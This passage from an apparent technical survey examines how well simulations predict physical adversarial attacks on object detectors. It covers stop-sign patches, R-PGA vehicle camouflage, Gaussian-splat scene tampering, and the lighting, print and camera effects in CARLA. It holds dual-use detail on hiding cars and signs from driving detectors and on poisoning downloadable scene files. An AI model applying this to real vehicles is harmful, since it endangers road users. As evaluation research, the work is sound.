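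Part of the gap could come from the patches themselves, because the team optimised a separate set for each test. In a further experiment, they rendered small patches optimised in the simple simulation onto the photographs. Against the hardened detectors, these patches succeeded on 2.7% of signs for Faster R-CNN, 12.2% for YOLOF and 0.4% for DINO. If these are the patches behind the table's simple-simulation figures, as seems likely, most of the gap comes from the rendering and the variety of real signs. Lighting accounts for a good deal of it, since leaving out the lighting step raised the ASR by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. The choice of geometric transform mattered less. Zhou and colleagues found the same order of importance for car camouflage in CARLA.

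Hingun and colleagues suggest that patch attacks may be less of a threat than researchers had believed. In a larger version of the test, with 100 classes of sign, the small patch increased the share of signs that ordinary detectors missed by only 11 to 18 points. But REAP is a digital benchmark, so its patches have no printing errors or gloss and never pass through a lens. The attack was also fairly weak, because it used one patch for all signs of a class and optimised it on only five photographs per class (50 in the 11-class version). A patch made for one sign succeeded against hardened Faster R-CNN 16.0% of the time, compared with 5.1% for the shared patch. REAP's results are good reason to distrust the simple simulation, but its success rates still need to be checked against printed patches.

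### Rebuilding an object from photographs

A photograph shows a patch only from where the photographer stood. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) introduced 3D Gaussian splatting, which can show the scene from other viewpoints. From photographs of a static scene, standard software works out where each camera stood and produces a sparse cloud of 3D points. Each point becomes a Gaussian, a soft blob that is densest at its centre. Each blob has a position, an opacity, a colour, and a scale and rotation that set its shape and orientation as an ellipsoid.

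To render a view, the software projects the blobs onto the image and blends them from front to back. The colour of a pixel is

$$C = \sum_i c_i\, \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its opacity at that pixel. If the front blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, the front one supplies 60% of the light and the next 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The software compares the result with the real photograph, uses the gradient to adjust the blobs, and adds or removes some along the way. The scenes that Kerbl and colleagues tested needed one to five million blobs. An attacker can use the same gradients to change the blobs' colours until a detector fails.

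A photograph doesn't record paint and light separately, which is a problem for attack tests. A white door in shade and a grey door in sun can produce the same pixel, and the blob stores only the resulting colour. A car photographed at noon therefore keeps its noon shadows in a dusk scene, and a camouflage optimised on it has been exposed to only one kind of light.

Relightable splatting tries to undo the mixture. It estimates each blob's albedo (the surface's own colour), roughness, metallic quality and surface direction $n$, and then computes the light that reaches the camera in direction $\omega_o$:

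$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_\Omega f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i)\,(\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

The integral sums the light $L_i$ arriving from every direction $\omega_i$ above the surface, weighted by how the material reflects it towards the camera, $f_r$, and by how directly it hits the surface. With material and lighting separated, a user can change the lighting from noon to dusk without changing the albedo. This separation is an estimate, because many combinations of material and lighting fit the same photographs.

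### R-PGA in CARLA and on a model car

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, use relightable splatting to design vehicle camouflage. Their earlier attack, PGA, used ordinary splatting, and its optimiser could give the same spot on a car different colours for different viewpoints. No single print can do that. R-PGA changes only the albedo, which is the same from every side. It works as follows:

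1. A segmentation model cuts the car out of images taken from many sides, and the software fits relightable blobs to the car alone. Doing this for the whole scene failed because the cameras saw its edges from too few angles.
2. The program chooses a camera position and lighting, and renders the car with its current pattern.
3. An image-translation network repaints the original background to match the new lighting.
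4. YOLOv3 processes the combined image, and the gradient of its confidence changes the albedo in the camouflaged area.
5. After 20,000 rounds of steps 2 to 4, the team converts the blobs' colours into a surface texture for printing.

EOT would normally draw the conditions in step 2 evenly, so a pattern can have a good average while failing reliably from certain angles. R-PGA keeps a difficulty score $h_i$ for each condition $c_i$ and draws the difficult ones more often:

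$$h_i \leftarrow \mu h_i + (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}, \qquad P(c_i) = \frac{e^{h_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{h_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the latest loss under that condition. The loss is high when YOLOv3 still recognises the car. With Lou and colleagues' settings ($\mu = 0.5$, $\tau = 1$), a condition that scores one point higher than another comes up about 2.7 times as often.

R-PGA can work from real photographs, but for its main simulated test the team rebuilt the car from CARLA images for a fair comparison with older attacks. They also trained the background network on 21,600 pairs of CARLA images. The simulated results are therefore weak evidence about the benefit of real recordings. In 4,320 CARLA test images, R-PGA cut the average AP over six detectors from 0.613 for the unpainted car to 0.068. The AP rose to 0.126 without relighting, 0.107 without the repainted backgrounds and 0.097 without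 the focus on difficult conditions. The attack was much less effective against two stronger detectors, lowering AP from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP.

For the physical test, the team printed the camouflages as stickers for a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200 photographs per method. The table compares YOLOv3's AP in the two tests. RAUCA-E2E is Zhou and colleagues' follow-up to RAUCA, and GCAC and GRAC are 2025 attacks that share some authors with R-PGA.

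| Camouflage | AP in CARLA | AP on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.525 | 0.913 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 0.627 |
| GCAC | 0.121 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.345 |
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 |

R-PGA ranks first and DTA last in both tests, but ACTIVE moves from fifth to second. Of the 15 pairs of attacks, 12 keep their order. The agreement may be weaker than that, because another table in the paper assigns the CARLA scores differently among the other five attacks, and with those labels only nine pairs keep their order. R-PGA's effect is also smaller on the model car, where it cuts YOLOv3's AP to 31% of the AP for the unpainted car, compared with 4% in CARLA.

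The two tests used different camera positions, so the renderer isn't the only possible cause. In CARLA, the cameras were 5 to 20 metres from the car at ten heights, from ground level to directly overhead. The real camera took pictures at two angles from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres for a full-size car.

Lighting clearly affected the results on the model car. GCAC's AP was 0.23 in normal light, 0.64 in strong light and 0.82 in low light, while R-PGA's stayed between 0.18 and 0.36. That fits the argument for varying the light during optimisation, but ACTIVE's AP varied slightly less than R-PGA's, from 0.24 to 0.40, without relightable splatting. The team didn't test a random sticker or repeat the ablation on the model car, so R-PGA's lead of 0.04 over ACTIVE there could come from the splatting, the focus on difficult conditions or chance.

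### Colours that exist only in the renderer

Ordinary splatting lets a blob's colour depend on the viewing direction $d$ so that it can imitate reflections, which move as the camera moves. In each colour channel,

$$c(d) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{2} \sum_{m=-\ell}^{\ell} k_{\ell m}\, Y_{\ell m}(d)$$

The spherical harmonics $Y_{\ell m}$ are fixed, smooth functions of direction, and the software fits their nine weights $k_{\ell m}$ to the photographs. The first function is constant, and the other eight vary with direction. The weights are not constrained to match a lamp or a material, so they will fit any smooth change of colour in the training images.

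In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025), Hull, Yang and colleagues exploit this freedom with an attack called CLOAK. They rendered a car in Blender from 210 positions, with normal paint in 110 views, a road texture in 80 overhead views and a stop sign in 20 views from behind. A splat trained on these images shows each appearance from the directions in which it was rendered. YOLOv8 detected the car in 80 of the 110 normal views and missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. However, they did not test normal paint from overhead, and YOLOv8 is poor at recognising cars from above. In the group's next paper, YOLOv8's average precision for three unaltered cars seen from overhead was 0.31 to 0.47.

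The second attack, DAGGER, edits the blobs directly by following the gradient of Faster R-CNN's loss. After 11 steps, the detector labelled a car as a person with over 70% confidence. The experiment changed only the blobs' colours, but the attack as defined can also change their position, size and transparency, which could make a car partly see-through.

*ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a finished scene file, such as one from a public website. An image generator edits about 25 views per target region, and further training builds those edits into the splat while keeping the other views unchanged. Among views in which a detector had found the unaltered object, the attack hid a car disguised as grass in 65.4% of 509 cases and as road in 50.7%. It hid a stop sign disguised as a clock in 58.6% of 707 cases. Results for individual detectors ranged from 11% to 100%.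 Hull and colleagues present this as a digital threat and leave printed objects out of scope. Anyone who tests a car's software on a downloaded scene could still blame the detector for a failure that the file caused.

Ordinary paint couldn't fully reproduce this effect. Matte paint looks nearly the same colour from every direction. Gloss adds highlights, but their colour and position depend on the light, so they can't make one spot look green from the side and grey from above, as a blob in *ComplicitSplat* does. Lenticular prints, the ridged plastic sheets on some novelty postcards, show different pictures from different angles, but neither paper tests one on a real object.

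Paint could reproduce part of the effect, however. People on the pavement can't see much of a car's roof, so an attacker could paint a road on the roof and leave the doors unchanged. When Hull and colleagues restricted each blob to one constant colour, the grass disguise still cut YOLOv8's AP from 0.31 to 0.03 in the target views, against 0.02 for the full version. The constant-colour version was somewhat weaker against DETR, where AP was 0.20 instead of 0.11. The changing colours mainly hide the disguise from other viewpoints.

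More generally, let $F$ be all the appearances that a simulator allows and $B$ the smaller set that someone could build. For any simulated success rate $s$,

$$\max_{x \in F} s(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in B} s(x)$$

An optimiser that searches all of $F$ may therefore reach a success rate that no real object could match, even if the renderer draws every buildable object perfectly. For example, it might make one spot dark from the left and light from the right. A printer can give that spot only one colour, perhaps a mid-grey that fools the detector from neither side. Testing more viewpoints in the same renderer won't reveal the problem, because the spot has the right colour in each of them. Fixing the colour before optimisation, as R-PGA does, at least restricts the optimiser to patterns with one colour per spot.

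The inequality also makes some failed attacks more informative. If a thorough search can't fool a detector even with paint that can't be made in reality, limiting the search to real paint won't do better in the same simulator.

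## Paint, print, light and weather on the attacking surface

The light a camera receives from a painted or printed spot depends on the paint or ink, the lighting, the gloss of the surface, and any dirt, water or haze in between. Most attack pipelines reduce this to one multiplication and one addition per colour channel. This approximation is fair for a matte poster in daylight but poor for a clear-coated bonnet or a sign lit by headlights.

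### From a spectrum to three numbers

Daylight mixes wavelengths from about 400 nanometres (violet) to 700 (red). A surface reflects some share of the light at each wavelength, and a camera pixel adds up what comes back through a red, green or blue filter. Its value in channel $k$ is

$$c_k = \int E(\lambda)\,\rho(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

Here $E$ is the strength of the light at wavelength $\lambda$, and $S_k$ is the combined sensitivity of the filter and sensor. The albedo $\rho$ is the share of light the surface reflects, from 0 for perfectly black to 1 for perfectly white. Renderers normally store only three albedos per point, for red, green and blue, and replace the integral with $c_k \approx E_k\,\rho_k$.

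The shortcut fails when the light's spectrum has narrow peaks. Suppose the red filter passes two bands of wavelengths equally. Ink A reflects 50% of both bands, while ink B reflects 90% of the first and 10% of the second. If daylight contains equal amounts of both bands, the two inks give the same red value, so a three-channel renderer represents them identically. Under a lamp that emits only the second band, ink A is five times as bright as ink B. A pattern can therefore gain or lose edges when the street lamps come on, and no value of $E_k$ reproduces that. Print is prone to this because a printer mixes a few inks to match a colour under one standard light, without matching the original's reflectance spectrum.

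Albedo gives the amount of reflected light but not its direction. For that, a renderer needs the bidirectional reflectance distribution function (BRDF), which relates the light arriving from each direction to the light leaving in every other. It is the $f_r$ in the integral for relightable splatting. For a perfectly matte surface, $f_r$ has the same value in all directions, $\rho/\pi$. With one distant lamp, the integral then shrinks to

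$$L_o = \frac{\rho}{\pi}\, E_0 \cos\theta$$

where $E_0$ is the light falling on a surface that faces the lamp and $\theta$ is the angle by which the surface turns away from it. A door turned 60 degrees away from the sun gets half as much light as one that faces it. The camera's position doesn't appear in the formula, so a matte pattern looks equally bright from every side.

REAP and RAUCA share the form $c = a\rho + b$. The light factor here is $a$, while gloss and haze belong in $b$.

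### What gloss and haze do to contrast

Take two printed colours with albedos of 0.6 and 0.1. In white light of strength 1, their contrast is 6 to 1. Halving the light gives 0.3 and 0.05, which is still 6 to 1. Gloss that adds 0.2 to both has a much larger effect:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.1} = 6, \qquad \frac{0.6 + 0.2}{0.1 + 0.2} \approx 2.7$$

A longer exposure can't restore the lost contrast, because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

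An added 0.2 is ordinary for a car. Clear coat reflects about 4% of the light that hits it head-on, about 20% at 72 degrees from the perpendicular, and nearly all of it at the shallowest angles. Under an evenly grey sky, a matte white bonnet would look as bright as the sky. The sky's reflection in a clear-coated bonnet viewed at 72 degrees therefore adds 0.2 on the albedo scale, ignoring the light that the coat keeps from the paint below. A camera in an oncoming car usually views the bonnet at an even shallower angle, where a pattern could fade almost completely even if it stays clear on a door seen head-on.

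Haze also adds light, by scattering it towards the camera, and dims the light from the pattern. If the haze lets 80% of the pattern's light through and adds 0.2, the two colours become 0.68 and 0.28, a contrast of 2.4 to 1. At twice the distance, it lets 64% through and adds 0.36, so the contrast drops to 1.8 to 1.

Randomly changing brightness and contrast during optimisation can imitate haze reasonably well, because haze affects a flat patch almost evenly. These changes can't replace a missing shadow. They also can't imitate a highlight, because a highlight covers only part of the pattern and moves with the camera.

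### Colours that a printer can make

A standard image file can specify about 16.7 million colours. A printer can produce a smaller range, called its gamut, which usually lacks the most saturated greens and blues. The printing software replaces unavailable colours with similar ones, and the result also depends on the ink and paper.

The usual remedy during optimisation is a non-printability score, the kind of term that the 2018 stop-sign attack uses to favour printable colours. The attacker prints a colour chart, photographs or scans it, and makes a list $C$ of the colours that came out. Each pixel $p$ of the pattern then gets a penalty:

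$$\text{NPS}(p) = \prod_{c \in C} \lvert p - c \rvert$$

The penalty is zero if $p$ matches any colour on the list exactly. Otherwise, multiplying the distances can give a smaller penalty to a colour that is farther from the nearest printable one. In a single channel with printable values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a pixel value of 0 gets a penalty of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045. A value of 0.3 gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024, although it is twice as far from the nearest printable value. A common variant avoids this by using only the distance to the nearest colour.

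Both versions of the score favour colours that the printer can make, but neither gives the file values that produce them. If the printer turns a file value of 0.8 into 0.6, a pattern with a file value of 0.6 may print darker than intended. Correcting this requires a table that matches file colours to printed colours. The list of printable colours is also valid only for the paper, light and camera used for the chart. Because the score treats each pixel separately, it doesn't account for ink that spreads across fine edges, and it also leaves out gloss.

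### A hue changed with a lamp and on a computer

In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested whether digital edits affect a patch attack in the same way as the real changes they imitate. They placed a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person indoors in front of a webcam. They printed the patch on ordinary paper with a standard printer, using a pattern from an existing attack on YOLOv3 that suppresses detections without covering the objects. In most tests, the patch took up a quarter of the image's width.

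Schack and colleagues then turned the patch, changed its size, and varied the brightness and hue of the scene. For the digital tests, they inserted the patch into an image and made corresponding changes. They scored each test by the detector's mAP, which is lower when the attack is stronger.

| Change | Effect on the real patch | Effect on the digital patch |
|---|---|---|
| Turn around the x or y axis | Keeps working up to about 40 degrees | Same |
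| Turn around the z axis | Stops working beyond about 20 degrees | Same |
| Larger patch | Hides more objects | Same, with a stronger effect |
| Brighter scene | Stops working once bright areas turn pure white | None across the range tested |
| Different hue | Stops working between 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel | Slight disturbance between 150 and 200 degrees |

The geometric changes had consistent effects in both settings, although the digital patch was stronger overall. The effects of brightness and hue differed between the two settings. For the brightness test, the team fixed the camera's exposure time and varied the room's light from 4 to 61 lux. In the brightest scenes, the detector did as well with the real patch as without it.

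For the hue test, the team lit the scene with an RGB lamp. In the example they highlight, mAP was 0.40 under the lamp and 0.14 after the digital change. They call this a discrepancy of about 64%, which is the gap of 0.26 divided by the real score. If all six objects count equally, the gap is equivalent to about one and a half objects. The team had trained a small neural network to make the digital version match the real photographs as closely as possible, and they conclude that colour transformations alone don't capture the lamp's effect. Their comparison across the whole colour wheel was simpler and changed only the hue value of the digital image.

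One possible reason for the mismatch is that real light is multiplied by the surface's albedo. For example, a red ink might have albedos of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) in the three channels and a yellow ink (0.8, 0.8, 0.1). A digital hue shift of 240 degrees turns them into blue (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and magenta (0.8, 0.1, 0.8), which are still easy to tell apart. A pure blue lamp turns both into the same dark blue (0, 0, 0.1), so the edge between them disappears and no later adjustment of the picture can recover it. Blue and violet light fall within the range where the real patch failed.

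Schack and colleagues offer another possible reason. The patch was optimised on COCO, a standard set of photographs whose hues they describe as mostly yellow and green, so the optimisation included few red or violet scenes. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The study is small, with one indoor scene and one lamp. The team repeated the brightness and hue tests with a second webcam, so a quirk of one camera probably didn't cause the results. But the hue result is evidence against digital colour edits, such as the random colour changes in many EOT pipelines, rather than against rendering in general. The study didn't include a renderer that multiplies each albedo by the colour of the lamp, which would make the red and yellow inks merge as they should.

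In the study's purely digital tests, reducing the number of colours in the image left the patch about as effective as before, whereas strong blurring removed its effect. In printing, a small palette may therefore weaken a patch less than blurring does. However, reducing the palette replaces each colour with a similar one, while a badly calibrated printer can shift all the pattern's colours in the same direction.

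### Road signs and curved bodywork

Many road signs have retroreflective sheeting, a layer of tiny glass beads or prisms that sends headlight beams back towards the car. Its BRDF has a sharp peak in the direction of the lamp, which a matte surface lacks. In headlights, such a sign can look hundreds of times brighter to the driver than white paper.

A paper sticker blocks the reflective sheeting beneath it. By day, the camera sees the sticker's colours, but in headlights even its white areas look almost black next to the sign. The optimised pattern then becomes a dark rectangle, much like an unoptimised control patch of the same size. The sticker may still hide the sign from a detector, but the pattern would contribute little to that effect. A renderer that treats the sign as matte would show the pattern clearly at night and could overestimate or underestimate the attack's effectiveness.

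A printed pattern is hard to fit to a car because a flat sheet can't cover a surface that curves in two directions without stretching or wrinkling. Even the hand-adjusted map that Liu and colleagues use leaves slight distortion. If vinyl stretches by 3% over a one-metre panel, the far edge of the pattern moves three centimetres. The installer also has to cut the sheet at door edges and around handles, and the pattern may not line up across the gap. In a renderer, the pattern fits the digital car perfectly in every frame. Randomly shifting and stretching each panel's pattern during optimisation would at least make it less likely to produce an attack that depends on a perfect join.

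### Dirt, fading and water

Dust covers part of the pattern with its own colour. If dust with albedo $d$ covers a share $q$ of the surface, the camera sees an average albedo of

$$\rho' = (1-q)\,\rho + q\,d$$

Dust that covers 30% of the surface and has an albedo of 0.3 changes printed albedos of 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.51 and 0.16, reducing their contrast from 6 to 1 to 3.2 to 1. Road dirt is rarely this even. It collects low on the doors and behind the wheels, so it may hide one part of a camouflage pattern and leave the roof clean.

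Fading lightens the dark areas most. If the darker ink's reflectance rises from 0.1 to 0.25 while the lighter ink's stays at 0.6, the contrast drops from 6 to 1 to 2.4 to 1. Inks also fade at different speeds, often magenta and yellow first, which changes the hue. Unlike a coloured lamp, fading changes the print permanently and doesn't affect the rest of the scene.

Water can raise or lower the contrast of an attack pattern. It soaks into paper or asphalt and darkens it, often by a larger factor in the dark areas than in the light ones, which raises the contrast. A film of water on top adds reflections, which lower the contrast. Vinyl and car paint absorb almost no water, so reflections and droplets matter more on those surfaces.

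These calculations give the change in contrast but not the change in attack success. Measuring the change in attack success would require photographing the same print when new and after months outdoors, and photographing an unoptimised print that had weathered beside it. Schack and colleagues list outdoor light, weather, patch materials and print quality among the factors they didn't vary.

### Paint and weather in CARLA

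CARLA's *Content authoring* guide describes a ready-made car paint material with a base colour and a clear coat of adjustable gloss and roughness. The material can also include metal flakes, patches of dust and "orange peel", the slight ripples in factory paint. The guide recommends subtle roughness settings for realism but doesn't base them on measurements of real paint. Anyone adding an adversarial texture also has to choose a suitable material for it, as Zhou and colleagues did when they switched from car paint to a sticker material to match their physical test.

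CARLA has 14 weather settings, including the sun's height and direction, cloud, rain, fog, dust storms and wetness. The default weather is dry and clear, with the sun 75 degrees above the horizon. The sun never rises above about 62 degrees in London, so a test with the default settings has shorter shadows than any real test there. Raising the wetness setting may not make an adversarial patch look wet, because a scene-wide value in Unreal changes only the materials built to respond to it.

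Attack studies have used only some of these controls. Zhou and colleagues created their first 16 weather conditions by combining four fog densities with sun heights of −90, −30, 30 and 90 degrees. They later noticed that CARLA stays dark whenever the sun is below the horizon. Half of the conditions were night scenes, and the two night settings largely duplicated each other. Their follow-up uses −90, 10, 45 and 90 degrees. The 10-degree sun is a useful addition because it casts long shadows and lights the sides of a car more directly than the roof.

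According to comments in CARLA's *Weather.cpp* (2026 source code), some of the simulator's lighting values follow physics. For example, the code now gives bounced light its physical strength, overriding older settings that flattened shadows and differed between maps. The standard sky had multiplied bounced sunlight by 0.3, while the Town10 map had multiplied it by 3. The same patch under the same sun could therefore receive very different light from its surroundings on different maps.

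Other values are chosen to make the picture convincing. The code makes the moon about four times its real width because that "reads better on screen". The simulated clouds lose much of the light that a thick real layer would pass down, so the code makes them glow to replace it. In heavy rain, it cuts this glow to a quarter and triples a separate setting for light from the sky, which darkens the clouds while the ground stays lit. The developers compared the result with footage of real rain, but matching the brightness of the sky in a video is a looser check than measuring the light that falls on a car door. The code also specifies the colours of its cloud and city glow as red, green and blue values, so it can't reproduce the way two inks can match in daylight but differ under a lamp.

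The comments report two timing faults that could distort an attack test. Town10 kept its daytime lighting for 24 seconds after a sudden change from day to night. The current code shortens the delay to about six seconds, but an automated test that changes the weather and takes a picture immediately would still record the wrong light. The second fault, which the developers have fixed, made direct sunlight flicker on or off in 12 of 120 frames in another town when the sun was low and moving. A detector that missed a car in one of those frames may have been reacting to the flicker rather than the camouflage.

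The version of CARLA also matters. *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!* (MattRoweEAIF, 2024) announced a move from Unreal Engine 4.26 to 5.5, which added Lumen, a newer system for bounced light and reflections. The older branch continued alongside it, and the current documentation describes CARLA 1.0, which runs on Unreal Engine 5.8. Zhou and colleagues used Unreal Engine 4, so rerunning their textures in the current version would be one way to change only the renderer.

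A simulator can also change the weather in its images without computing any light. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) describes the addition of Cosmos Transfer1, an Nvidia model that restyles CARLA's images according to a text prompt. It can change the weather and lighting, but also the buildings and vehicles. This is useful for training data but risky for an attack test, because the model may repaint the adversarial texture along with the street. A failed attack could then mean either that the pattern is weak in rain or that the model altered it.

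Measured materials would address a different weakness, the gloss values set by hand. Epic Games' *What's New?* announces Unreal support for AxF, X-Rite's file format for storing measurements of real surfaces. A researcher could use it to give a simulated car the measured reflectance of real clear coat. Someone would still have to measure the adversarial print on the vinyl or paper used in the road test, because a library of car paints won't contain it.

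## What the camera adds and simulators leave out

A real camera blurs the light from a painted or printed surface, records it with some error, measures only one colour at each pixel and then processes the result. Most of these steps weaken the fine detail in an adversarial pattern, though sharpening can strengthen it. CARLA simulates only some of them. How much these steps matter depends first on how many pixels the pattern covers.

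### Pixels on the target

A camera's focal length in pixels, $f$, follows from its image width $W$ and its horizontal field of view $\varphi$. An object of width $w$ at distance $d$ then spans $s$ pixels:

$$f = \frac{W}{2\tan(\varphi/2)}, \qquad s = \frac{f\,w}{d}$$

The *Sensors reference* for CARLA's older line, which runs on Unreal Engine 4, gives the standard colour camera a default image of 800 by 600 pixels and a 90-degree field of view. That makes the focal length $f$ 400 pixels, so a stop sign 0.75 metres wide spans 10 pixels at 30 metres. For a camera with an image 1,920 pixels wide and a 60-degree field of view, $f$ is about 1,663 pixels and the same sign spans 42 pixels. The sign would have to be 125 metres from this second camera to span only 10 pixels.

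When the sign is 10 pixels across, each pixel averages a 7.5-centimetre square of it. The 10-inch patch from the REAP benchmark would span three or four pixels, compared with 14 in the sharper image. An attack that fails at 30 metres in CARLA may therefore fail only because the default camera can't resolve it. Low resolution can also make an attack look more successful than it is, because a detector may miss a 10-pixel sign whatever is stuck to it, and the simpler ASR formula counts that miss as a success.

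The detector's input size also matters, because many detectors shrink an image before processing it. If a detector reduces the 1,920-pixel image to 640 pixels, the sign shrinks from 42 pixels to 14. Two tests at the same distance can therefore differ threefold in the detail that reaches the model.

Fine textures also depend on how the engine draws them. Unreal keeps each texture at several resolutions and loads the sharpest when a camera needs it. A patch photographed before its sharpest version loads would look blurred. CARLA's *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026), the camera code for the newer line on Unreal Engine 5, raises the loading priority around a new camera for two seconds so that full detail loads sooner for its first images. The code also offers the option of DLSS, Nvidia's neural upscaler, which lets the engine render at as little as 25% of the requested resolution and fills in the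 rest. Computers without an Nvidia card use simple interpolation instead, so the same script could produce different images of the same patch on different computers.

### What CARLA's standard camera includes

The table is ordered from the lens to the finished file. It is based on the *Sensors reference*, except for the link between motion blur and exposure, which comes from the 2026 code.

| Step | CARLA's standard camera |
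|---|---|
| Lens | Approximates distortion, flare, glow around bright lights, dark corners and limited focus |
| Exposure | Approximates it, automatically by default |
| Motion blur | Approximates it; the 2026 code calculates its length from the exposure time |
| Rolling shutter | No setting |
| Colour filter array | No setting; every pixel receives all three colours |
| Photon and read noise | One "grain jitter" effect without settings of its own |
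| White balance | Fixed colour temperature, 6,500 kelvin by default |
| Tone mapping | Adjustable curve like that of photographic film |
| Sharpening | No setting |
| Compression | None; returns uncompressed pixels |

In CARLA, a single switch turns off grain, flare, glow, automatic exposure and several other camera effects. Two studies that both report "CARLA images" may therefore have simulated quite different cameras.

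### Lens and exposure

Lens blur spreads each point of the pattern over its neighbours. If the blur is as wide as the pattern's smallest blocks, it averages them into a dull colour. CARLA's default focus is at 10 metres, so more distant objects are slightly out of focus, while a real car camera usually focuses far ahead. Flare and glow add light across the pattern and lower its contrast, as haze does.

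Exposure does the most damage at the top of the range, where pixels clip at a maximum value of 1. Suppose a patch has a light grey that records as 0.6 and a near-white that records as 0.9. With an exposure 1.7 times as long, both exceed 1 and come out as the same pure white. The gradient of a clipped pixel is zero, so an optimiser can't use it to adjust the patch.

Copying CARLA's exposure settings between Linux and Windows may accidentally over- or underexpose the patch. In the older line of CARLA releases, the default exposure compensation is +0.75 on Linux, which makes the image about 1.7 times brighter, and 0 on Windows. A comment in the newer code explains that the two systems gave different images at the same setting.

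According to comments in CARLA's code, a new camera's automatic exposure would normally start from a default value and take seconds to adapt, which used to make the sky flash white. The current code settles the exposure from the second picture onwards, but an automated test that creates a new camera for every viewpoint and keeps only its first picture would still photograph the pattern at an unsettled exposure.

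### Motion during the exposure

A sign beside the road slides towards the edge of the image as the car approaches. If the sign is $X$ metres to the side and $d$ metres ahead, a car moving straight at speed $v$ smears it during an exposure of $t$ seconds by

$$b = \frac{f\,X\,v\,t}{d^2}$$

pixels. Dividing by the sign's width in pixels gives $Xvt/(dw)$, which doesn't depend on the camera's resolution. At 20 metres per second, with the sign 3 metres to the side and 10 metres ahead, a 20-millisecond exposure smears it by 16% of its width, or 12 centimetres. Blocks narrower than that would largely merge in the direction of motion. With an exposure of 0.1 milliseconds the smear is less than a millimetre.

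CARLA's developers give those two exposure times for a car camera at night and by day. Their newer code estimates the exposure time from the scene's brightness, keeps it between 0.05 and 20 milliseconds, and sets the blur to match. Without this feature, the code leaves motion blur off below 1,920 by 1,080 pixels "as before", so earlier tests at the default image size probably had none, even though the older reference lists a default strength of 0.45. The missing blur hardly matters for a daytime attack, but success at night without blur is weak evidence that an attack would work on a moving car.

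Most car cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image one row at a time. If a sensor takes 20 milliseconds to read 1,080 rows, it reads a sign 125 pixels tall in 2.3 milliseconds. The sign in the example moves at about 1,000 pixels per second in the 1,920-pixel image, so its bottom edge shifts by roughly two pixels relative to its top. The small random tilts in most EOT procedures easily cover a shift of this size.

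A simulator that draws the whole frame at one instant cannot reproduce the effect of attacks with flickering light. A lamp that flashes 1,000 times a second goes through 20 cycles while the sensor reads one frame, row by row. If the exposure is short enough, some rows are exposed while the lamp is on and others while it is off, so the image shows about 20 pairs of bright and dark bands. The simulator produces an evenly lit or evenly dark image instead.

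### One colour per pixel, with noise

A colour sensor has a filter over each pixel. In the usual arrangement, half the pixels measure green, a quarter red and a quarter blue, and software estimates each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours, a step called demosaicing. A sign 10 pixels wide covers about 100 pixels, of which only about 25 measure red. A pattern that alternates between red and blue from one pixel to the next can therefore fade or turn into colours that were never on the sign, whereas a renderer that computes all three colours at every pixel preserves it.

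Noise comes partly from the light itself, which arrives in separate photons, and partly from the electronics that read the sensor. If a pixel collects $N$ electrons on average and the electronics add a random error of $r$ electrons, the total noise is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{N + r^2}$$

In a dark scene where a white surface gives 100 electrons per pixel and the read noise $r$ is 5 electrons, patches with albedos of 0.6 and 0.1 give 60 and 10 electrons, with noise of about 9 and 6. The eye or a detector can still tell them apart. Albedos of 0.5 and 0.45 give 50 and 45 electrons, with noise of about 9 each, so the two can't be distinguished from single pixels. Noise should therefore harm a subtle texture much more than a bold patch.

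CARLA's grain is cosmetic by comparison. Its simulated satellite positioning and motion sensors have explicit noise levels and a seed for repeating the same random errors, but CARLA lists neither for the colour camera. In the newer code, the motion-blur function is based on the assumption that a camera raises its gain when a 20-millisecond exposure isn't long enough. Gain amplifies noise as well as the picture, but the function adjusts only the blur.

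Other simulators show that these omissions are avoidable. The colour camera in Unity's sensor kit imitates demosaicing artefacts. The driving simulator monoDrive has settings for the colour filter, noise, and minimum and maximum shutter times. But one of its published sample configurations leaves the colour filter off and the noise at zero, so a study has to report the settings as well as the simulator.

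### How processing changes the pattern

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors so that white objects look white. This shifts the pattern's hues but preserves its contrast within each channel unless the brighter parts clip. Automatic white balance sets these factors from the whole image. Unity's version treats the entire view as a white reference. If a large red camouflage raises the average red value from 0.4 to 0.5, such a method cuts the red factor by 20%, and the rest of the street turns bluer. CARLA's white balance setting is fixed, so it can't reproduce the color shift that the camouflage causes.

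Tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the limited range of an image file. With CARLA's default gamma of 2.2, two surfaces whose brightness differs by 6 to 1 get pixel values that differ by about 2.3 to 1. This compression is harmless in itself, since detectors learn from images with similar encoding. But the curve also flattens near black and white, where it can merge colours that another camera keeps distinct. Many car cameras combine several exposures and brighten shadows separately, so they may preserve a pattern on the shaded side of a van that a single curve would lose.

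Researchers could at least match the curve to their own camera by photographing a colour chart, adjusting CARLA until a simulated chart gives similar values, and saving the settings to a file. CARLA's *Camera post-process presets* describes how to load that file into the colour camera. In the newer line, they should repeat the check on each map, because the camera code takes some settings from the map, including the overall colour tint.

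Sharpening works against blur. A common method subtracts a blurred copy from the image and adds a share $k$ of the difference back:

$$I' = I + k\,(I - \text{blur}(I))$$

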